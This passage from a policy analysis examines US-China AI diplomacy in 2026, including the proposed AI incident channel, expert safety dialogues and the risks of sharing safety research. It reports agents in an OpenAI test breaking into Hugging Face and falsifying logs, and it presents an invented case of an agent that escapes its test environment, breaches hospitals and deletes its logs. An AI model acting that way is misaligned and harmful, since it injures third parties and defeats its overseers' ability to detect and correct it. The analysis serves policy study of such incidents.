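China has been fairly consistent in supporting the two most general texts, the Hague call and the 2024 UN resolution, and staying out of those with more detailed commitments. It also did not endorse the US-led Political Declaration, which asks states to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024.

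The Seoul blueprint contained a promise on nuclear weapons close to the American one, covering actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. China declined the blueprint and accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later. Beijing may have objected to the word "informing", but the blueprint contained much else that it might have disliked. Washington had also included the broad nuclear promise in its first draft of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, but dropped it from the final version that November.

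The American position changed much more. Under Biden, the United States endorsed both REAIM texts and voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2025, under Trump, it voted against the same kind of resolution it had supported two years earlier, and against a new one on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed a list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. About 60 had backed each of the earlier REAIM texts. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while rivals move ahead.

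Nine months before Shenzhen, both governments declined to endorse the A Coruña principles, which included roughly the principle that Bessent says their leaders later agreed on. That principle was probably not the obstacle. The A Coruña text also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, whereas a remark between two presidents doesn't require either government to report anything.

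### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

The sceptical case is strongest on nuclear weapons. No leader in Washington or Beijing is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and leaders in both capitals have strong reasons to keep that power for themselves. On this view, the Lima sentence forbids something that nobody planned to do. American officers also learned nothing new from it, because the United States already had a stricter policy.

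Defenders can answer that the Lima statement changed more on the Chinese side. Dean had asked for a public promise in May 2024 because China had not made one. An official or engineer in Beijing who proposed automating part of the launch decision would now have to explain why the proposal did not contradict what Xi had said. Sullivan also recalled that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, which suggests that Beijing thought it was giving something up, although suspicion of American motives could explain the delay equally well.

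The declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought has a mixed record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made it in 1985. It helped because both governments were willing to negotiate the details, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, with inspections. In January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the declaration, but it did not restrain Russia, which had decided on war. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on special alert. The three leaders in Shenzhen repeated the declaration again, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called that positive but wanted "much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

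A promise to keep conventional weapons under human control would hold back both armed forces, which want to act faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American military have not passed. A rule that slowed these plans could prevent the fuel-truck strike. But because the rule would slow both sides, each would worry that the other was secretly ignoring it.

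Doctrine can narrow the problem without inspections. Each military could set a minimum review time or require a second source before a strike on the other's territory, and describe the rule to its rival. This would be a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. The rival could not confirm that officers followed the rule, but it would know what they were supposed to do. An officer under pressure to approve a strike could also cite a written order when refusing. So far, all an American officer could cite from the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with the Treasury secretary. A Chinese officer could cite Xi's general remark that AI should remain under human control, but it does not specify how long an officer may take to check a target.

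## The 2026 dialogue and the AI incident channel

In addition to the understanding on military decisions, the two governments have a broader dialogue on AI, which Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. The dialogue's most concrete result so far is the incident channel, but neither government has published how it would work.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

China announced the dialogue first. On 19 May, days after Trump's visit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to government talks, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Some weeks later, Asia Society noted that Washington had still not issued a matching statement, and took this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. In July, Reuters reported that officials were planning the first official AI talks under Trump. Chinese state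 media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month, according to Asia Times (2026).

The first round took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirms in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also chaired the AI round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel. The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten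 national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel in Washington a few days later. They also promised faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Their officials then described the purpose of the talks differently. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

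Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the incident channel and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the Reuters story. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary had not listed testing or human judgement as areas of work.

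Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November would advance the dialogue. Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither remark includes practical details about setting up a telephone line.

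### Two names and two deadlines

The White House published its fact sheet on the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government gave its version the next day. The table is based on the fact sheet as quoted in Stan and Berkowitz, and on the Chinese terms in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and EconoTimes.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
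| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The two versions contain little of substance, which is mostly why they agree on nearly all of it. The White House says that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese name for the dialogue keeps "AI". Since the Trump administration now uses its term for AI in general, the two names should cover the same systems. The difference could still cause trouble in an emergency, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. An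 official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that a faulty customer-service program was not an "SI incident".

The two versions differ less on dates. A meeting in October would have been on time under the American version but late under the Chinese one. United Daily News gives a third version, in which the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting as late as December.

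### No record of the November round

In mid-November United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. Their teams were settling the agenda and participants, partly in person and partly online. No other outlet appears to have given that date. As of 2 December there was no known public record that the round had taken place.

Five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as due in November, in a picture caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). This suggests that Caixin did not count the presidents' meeting as the November exchange, though it could in principle have counted.

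An AI round may have taken place unannounced on 27 November, but a postponement seems likelier, because the September round belonged to the trade consultations and the Chinese commerce ministry publicises those promptly. Chinese state media had reported the September round by 21 September, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry was just as quick to announce a meeting of the farm trade working group, another product of the summits. The group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced the meeting a day later, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. An unannounced round remains possible because the Chinese defence ministry, for example, is slower to publicise meetings. It discussed a meeting on military crisis communication, held in Washington on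 2 and 3 November, at a briefing on 13 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports.

The politics had also worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. On 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and its complaints included the limits on computing power and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to United Daily News. Beijing often complains like this while talks continue, so the statement does not prove that Beijing called off the round.

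Experts who spoke to VOA before the round had low expectations and would have counted an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices as a success. The next obvious occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026.

### Why incidents became the subject

When the presidents agreed to talk in May, runaway AI agents were still mostly a laboratory worry. Then came the summer's accidents at OpenAI.

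In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records, according to EconoTimes.

The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated it independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

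The timing of the incident is its most troubling feature for a warning system. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The American government therefore could not have learned from OpenAI whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

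None of these victims was Chinese, but a future victim could be, which would immediately raise the question of intent. This gave both governments a reason they had lacked in Geneva to discuss incidents. The Chinese delegates there had reportedly considered the danger theoretical. A promise to warn China of accidents also does not restrict any American model, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

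### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents domestically. They could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. He also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. For the channel to serve its purpose, the two sides also have to agree on what counts as an incident and know what happens after an alert.

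| Requirement | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Domestic duty to report | In part. Some American states require reports of critical incidents, but there is no federal duty. Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, under rules not written for harm that an AI system does abroad. |
| Definition of an incident | None published |
| Threshold for notice | None published |
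| Technical staff on call | Neither government has named any |
| Protection of sensitive details | No published rule |
| Agreed response to an alert | None published |

Officials may have settled some of this in private. If so, the companies that would supply the first report do not appear to know, which would defeat much of the purpose.

The threshold is probably the hardest item, because the proposals so far would cover very different events. Triolo suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An intrusion like the one in Australia would qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Under that threshold the Australian case would not qualify, since OpenAI found no sign that patient records were affected. The American proposal of September would cover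 it only if a portal for health statistics counted as a matter of national security.

A low threshold for reporting incidents produces many notices, mostly about events that did no damage, and each gives a rival an embarrassing story. A high threshold avoids this, but then the first message sent through the channel will be about a disaster, and the officials handling it will never have dealt with each other.

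Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can be expected to admit the first kind, or at least to consider admitting it. It will not give notice of its own attacks, and it may know very little about attacks by criminals on its territory. She adds that anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. A workable threshold may therefore need two levels, with routine accidents going to specialists and the most serious ones going directly to the leaders.

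### A hospital network goes down

Chan's example of an incident that should qualify is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The following case is an invented version of that example.

Suppose that at nine on a Tuesday morning, twelve hospitals in Chengdu lose access to their patient records. Doctors cancel operations and ambulances take patients elsewhere. The cause is an AI agent in a training run at an American laboratory. It got out of its test environment, logged in to the hospital network with a stolen password, crashed a database while searching it, and deleted the logs of its access. In California it is five on Monday afternoon, and nobody at the laboratory has noticed.

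By eleven, Chinese investigators have traced the intruder to rented servers in the United States and found that it erased traces of its activity. Both facts fit an accident just as well as an attack, since the agents at Hugging Face also tampered with logs. The evidence that could show which it was is in the laboratory's training records, which the investigators cannot see.

**Reporting.** If the laboratory takes as long as OpenAI did in July, no American warning will come that week. Beijing would have to send the first message, asking whether the agent belongs to an American company. Bessent has described the channel only as a way for each government to report its own incidents. The phrase "communication channel" could also cover questions, but the two sides should agree in advance that a question is not an accusation. Suppose Beijing asks at noon, when it is eleven at night in Washington.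 Officials there have to call every large laboratory, and no federal law requires anyone to answer. One laboratory checks its systems, finds the run and stops it at two in the afternoon, Beijing time.

An American official now has to decide whether to tell Beijing, and the answer depends on how the rule defines a reportable incident. Chan's rule would require telling Beijing. If the rule covered only threats to national security, a lawyer could spend an hour on whether a threat to a Chinese hospital qualifies, while the laboratory's lawyers ask what the company would be admitting to.

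The message has to come from someone who understands the training records and reach someone who can compare them with the hospitals' systems. A bare statement that an American system had an accident would do little to convince Beijing, because a government that had attacked the hospitals would say the same thing. Beijing can check a message that names the servers, the stolen account and the minute of the first login. But the laboratory may not want to describe an unreleased model. If the agent had used an unknown software flaw instead of a password, American intelligence agencies might want to keep that flaw secret for their own use.

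Even a detailed message is limited evidence of an accident, since an attacker would also know the details. The message is more credible because the agent has stopped and the laboratory can hand over records that would take a lot of work to fake. Beijing would have a stronger reason to believe it if Washington had already reported several small accidents that the Chinese side had not discovered. This is the best argument for a low reporting threshold, and it applies equally to accidents that China causes in America.

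**After the alert.** By evening, Chinese leaders must choose whether to publicly blame the United States, strike back at American networks, or wait. A rule could make waiting easier. For example, it could require the country that caused the accident to stop the system at once and hand over records within 24 hours, and limit the other to defending its own networks during that time. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

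### The call that China did not take

Setting up a crisis line does not guarantee that both sides will use it. The United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up the Defense Telephone Link. Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on it on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down the Chinese balloon, but failed. The Chinese defence ministry explained a few days later that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

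The line between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The two governments set it up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It was originally a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and operators at both ends tested it around the clock. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were joining the war.

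Johnson explained something his own side was doing before the other side had to guess, which is close to what an AI incident channel is for. It also helped that his message was written. A written message arrives whether or not the recipient feels like talking, while a telephone call needs both sides to be willing to talk at the same time. Writing also gives translators and engineers an exact text to work from. An AI channel that carries written notices between permanently staffed offices, with a daily test message, would avoid the simplest way the Defense Telephone Link failed.

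It would not remove the political reason for the failure in February 2023, when China was embarrassed by the balloon and refused a call from the government it had offended. In the hospital case, the Americans are embarrassed and the Chinese badly want information, so Beijing would have strong reason to read the message. The danger is that Washington never sends it. The balloon precedent would be more worrying if a Chinese AI agent shut down hospitals in Ohio, because Beijing would have to volunteer an admission in the kind of situation in which it once refused a call.

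Triolo is more hopeful and thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high. Some recent military contacts support his view. The working group on crisis communication met in early November, and naval officers from both countries discussed safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, days after the new chip rule. But both meetings took place during a relatively friendly autumn, and the Defense Telephone Link also formally existed in friendly times, so the meetings may not show that a channel would work when tensions are high.

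### Who would pick up

Even if the call goes through, whoever answers it would face the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society finds in both capitals.

On the American side, the president listens to Bessent, who has a mandate to negotiate with China. His department has never had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expects the dialogue to stretch his small staff. CAISI has the testers but no power over companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which helped draft the June executive order, coordinates cyber defence and does not evaluate models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows how to protect networks but does not usually work on how AI models behave in training. The National Security Agency comes closest to having both skill and influence, but it is also an intelligence service that attacks foreign networks, and Asia Society doubts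 that it belongs in the first stages of a dialogue with China.

Authority in China is divided differently. He Lifeng oversees the trade negotiations, and the commerce ministry can use export controls, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, can intervene on strategic technology. The foreign ministry represents China on AI abroad but lacks the rank, budget or technical staff to direct anyone at home. Besides the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security enforces network security and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. Most of the testing expertise is at institutions with no official power, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Washington put the academy on an export blacklist in 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

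Asia Society's argument is convincing for common standards or joint testing, where someone has to both understand a model in depth and commit a government, but it explains less about the incident channel. A few competent people could write a definition, name a duty officer and list the laboratories' emergency numbers in a few weeks, and both countries have teams that respond to computer emergencies every day. The lack of a federal reporting duty is a political choice that more expertise would not change. Since September, the dialogue has also had two leaders with real authority, which the Geneva talks lacked.

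Putting the dialogue in a trade channel creates a different problem. Trade negotiators exchange information for concessions, but an accident report has to go out immediately, without asking for anything in return. The commerce ministry that announced the first AI round also attacked American technology controls on 1 December. Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in the economic channels that already handle them, but the AI dialogue is now in one of those channels too.

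Kimmel would bring companies and scientists in early, through a public call for comments like the one Washington issued for the Board of Trade. That could at least produce a list of people to call at night, but it would not help with how messages travel inside the Chinese government. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the Cyberspace Administration to reach the top quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it. The current arrangement suggests that American notices would go to He Lifeng's trade officials. In the hospital case, Xi could then hear from his cyber officials that the Americans had attacked before the trade officials had found anyone able to assess the American explanation.

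## Exchanging safety research without strengthening a rival

A government can warn its rival that an AI agent has escaped without revealing much about how to build one. Sharing methods for testing and controlling agents is riskier, because some of these methods also make models more capable. Chinese and American specialists have discussed such methods for years in dialogues that do not bind their governments.

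### Five meetings of scientists

Concordia AI, in Beijing, has counted twelve expert dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. One of the oldest, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, reports that this dialogue has had twelve rounds and has survived partly because private foundations, rather than either government, pay for it. According to Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), the expert dialogues cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures.

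The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most specific agreements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Andrew Yao (Tsinghua) and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua) started the dialogues in 2023. Participants sign a joint statement at each meeting. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

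| Meeting | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks from uncontrolled development. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. |
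| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good". States should prepare jointly for emergencies, demand safety guarantees from developers and pay for research on verification. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. An international body should help set red lines that others can verify. |
| London, 2026 | States should coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, protect critical infrastructure and get better at testing models. |

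The Beijing prohibitions became the reference point for later proposals. The Venice statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers show their own governments that their systems will not violate such prohibitions. It also suggests that countries could shut out products that fail to meet global standards. In London, the scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now.

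A professor can sign a ban on self-improving AI without giving anything up, so signatures from developers mean more. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. But the published lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The statements show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on how to describe the dangers, but they don't show that the companies would accept the limits.

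### Did anyone in government listen?

The nuclear statement in Lima is the clearest sign of the expert dialogue's influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had accepted human control of nuclear launches before the two presidents jointly affirmed it, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits their dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. The principle was already American policy, so the experts probably did more to persuade Beijing to accept it than to develop it.

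IDAIS participants also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. Several signatories already had government connections. Fu Ying is a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan leads a government committee of experts on AI governance. Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. In 2025, China's official safety framework added loss of control as a risk.

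This sequence is suggestive, but the first international AI safety summit and much more capable models also arrived in those years. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) broader explanation, a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and their inclusion in foreign summits and joint statements helped make the subject respectable as a possible policy priority in China. On this account, who signed the statements mattered more than how they were worded.

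The influence is harder to find in the United States. China Focus points out that the experts who meet Chinese colleagues mostly belong to different professional circles from those who advise Congress on competition with China. For example, nobody has a procedure for passing the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the American standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for foreigners to know whether they are hearing a personal opinion.

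Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet directly, and wants online or third-country venues where they can disagree without risking later travel problems or damage to their institutions' reputations.

### How a safety test can become a training tool

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes three ways safety research can strengthen a rival. One is through methods that can be used for any purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, whether the raters reward honesty or loyalty to the Communist Party. Another is through insights with unexpected uses. Research into the inner workings of models, done to find out whether they are safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be valuable to Chinese developers short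 of advanced chips.

The third way is the hardest to avoid, because it affects tests of dangerous abilities. Imagine a test of whether an AI agent can break into a company's network. Its designers need four things:

- a simulated network with realistic weaknesses;
- a list of tasks, from finding a password to copying a protected file;
- a program that checks automatically whether the agent has succeeded;
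- instructions and tools that bring out the agent's best performance, since a test that underestimates the danger is useless.

A developer who wanted a model to be better at hacking could use all four. The developer could train the model on the test by running it on the tasks thousands of times, having the checking program reward each success, and adjusting the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Even a developer who never trains on the test can use the score to see which experiments are working.

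The fourth item can be valuable by itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators and developers both adopted this instruction, which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A government that shares its best methods of this kind may immediately improve its rival's models.

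RAND accepted in January 2025 that Chinese researchers would discover most of this research anyway, but argued that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Chinese models have since come closer to American ones. Chinese developers therefore need less help, and a shared secret saves them less time, but losing a month is more serious when the whole American lead is only a few months.

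Much of the research is already public. American researchers co-author more AI papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country, and Bucknall and colleagues find that the same has been true of AI safety research since 2017. Secrecy in an official dialogue protects only what laboratories and governments have kept out of journals. That includes a great deal about cyber and weapons tests, but perhaps very little about general ideas for monitoring an agent.

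### Which research is safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of work by asking whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on the first two areas in the table than on the last two.

| Area | Why rivals might cooperate | What could go wrong |
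|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Both sides trust a method more if they helped design it. | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a designer hides a way to cheat. |
| Protocols and good practice | The work mostly writes down what both sides already know. | A government pushes standards that favour its own companies. |
| Shared infrastructure | Common software makes results comparable. | People use the software or computers for other purposes, or plant a backdoor. |
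| Evaluations | Each country can build on the other's test results. | The tests reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities, or what a government knows about weapons. |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. An evaluator who asks what data a developer used to train a model could learn a commercial secret, but a verifier who already has the model and a list of data only has to check whether the model was trained on that data. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, similarly limited what they could learn by fixing in advance how sharp the images could be. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, to prevent hidden ways of cheating.

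Protocols carry even less technical risk. Two governments could define an AI incident, agree on what a report should contain, or describe the steps a company should take when a model passes a danger threshold, without giving each other access to a model. The incident channel still has no published definition of an AI incident. American officials might also learn from China's experience. RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design it.

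The ranking has exceptions. Inspect, the British AI safety institute's software for running evaluations, reveals little by itself, whereas a shared cluster of powerful computers could help train a weapon. Tests for false or biased content are much less sensitive than tests for cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues also think work on testing the systems that monitor an AI is safer than work on testing the AI directly. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, similarly recommends methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally and for discouraging it from seeking excessive influence.

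Bucknall and colleagues looked only at the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work, so their ranking alone can't show which topics are worth cooperating on. A vague protocol is very safe to share because it contains almost nothing, but that also means it may prevent no accidents. A good test for biological weapons contains real knowledge, which makes it risky to share. Governments that choose topics only to minimize leaks will tend to choose the least useful ones.

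Sabotage may also worry officials more than the paper suggests. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database recently reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Whether or not that report is accurate, a Chinese agency would now have trouble defending the use of American safety software on its own models.

### 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable

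Sheehan's example of a technique worth sharing even with an adversary is one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If a Chinese AI agent causes four serious accidents in every million tasks, the technique would reduce that to three. The avoided accident might have hit an American hospital, and in return the agent would do its work slightly better. That looks like a good trade, and for many techniques it probably is.

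But the bargain depends on the agent doing the same amount of work afterwards. If its owner trusts it more and gives it a third more tasks, the number of accidents rises back to four. RAND compares this to people driving faster once they have seatbelts and brakes. The owner might also give the safer agent more dangerous work, in a power station or a military command post, where each accident does greater harm.

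The 2 percent figure can also mislead. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps in a row, and an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It completes the whole attack in about 12 percent of attempts. A 2 percent improvement raises its reliability at each step to 91.8 percent, and it then completes the attack in about 18 percent of attempts, an increase of about half. The same technique makes the agent 2 percent or about 50 percent more capable depending on which rate is measured, and there is no standard unit for safety either.

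The comparison also treats safety as protection against accidents. A model that reliably does what its operators want is safer if they are running a hospital, but it is a better weapon if they are planning an attack on a foreign power grid. So a method that makes models refuse requests from terrorists is more attractive to share than one that makes them obey their owners, even if both score 25 percent.

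Sheehan knows that the balance needs close watching. His numbers work as a rough first filter to rule out techniques that greatly improve capability but barely improve safety. They can't settle close cases, and most of the arguments in an official dialogue will be over those.

### Locks for Soviet bombs

The United States has deliberately made a rival's most dangerous technology safer before. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, when allied troops were guarding some of them and Washington feared that someone could fire one without permission. Early versions were fairly simple combination locks.

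In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks with Moscow, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would also have been disastrous for Americans. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this was possible because both governments clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because Americans could explain an early lock without revealing how the weapon worked. RAND adds that Soviet and American specialists already had a history of contact.

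The idea of sharing nuclear lock technology with China failed in the 1990s, although RAND thinks the circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories lacked a history of working together. They had begun regular exchanges only in the middle of the decade, and American accusations of nuclear espionage soon ended them. The locks had also become electronic and sat deep inside the weapon, so a useful explanation of them would have revealed more of the weapon's design.

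In Pakistan's case, American officials had a different objection. They feared that better locks would lead the country to keep its nuclear weapons closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger.

The precedent supports holding expert dialogues now, before anyone urgently needs them. Deciding what to share is harder with AI, because training an agent to follow instructions also makes it a better agent, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The closest AI equivalents to a lock are safeguards outside the model, such as a rule that two people must approve an agent's access to the internet, or a switch that cuts the connection. American experts could quickly explain either without discussing how anyone trained the model, but Chinese engineers could also devise both without American help.

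### What thirteen people thought could work

In Kimmel's poll from September 2026, seven former American officials were less hopeful about official talks than six participants in expert dialogues. The poll covered the political side of choosing topics by rating each of the twelve from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and value was how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

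The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the dialogue participants considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or soon-to-arrive models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- dangers from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

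Kimmel says the first three topics succeeded because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. He would start a working group on them with easy exchanges of information and deepen the cooperation later. Using new models to repair open-source software is not on this list, although it was one of only two topics that the former officials gave a better than even chance.

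The groups are so small that if one former official had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale. The respondents, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, may also share his opinions more than a random sample would. Former officials remember negotiations that failed, and people who give their time to expert dialogues presumably believe in them. Kimmel also did not poll a matching group of former Chinese officials, whose views on which topics are feasible matter just as much. The poll offers thirteen informed opinions but no basis for treating small differences between topics as real.

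Its most interesting result, that weapons of mass destruction rank near the top politically, conflicts with the advice on leakage. Bucknall and colleagues give tests for those weapons as an example of safety work that involves sensitive national security information. The governments can avoid part of the conflict by keeping their test questions private and sharing other things. They could compare how they decide that a model is too dangerous to release, describe misuse attempts that companies have caught, or agree on kinds of help that no public model should give. But at some point each side will want to know whether the other's tests are any good, and a general description can't show that.

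### How seriously does China take these risks?

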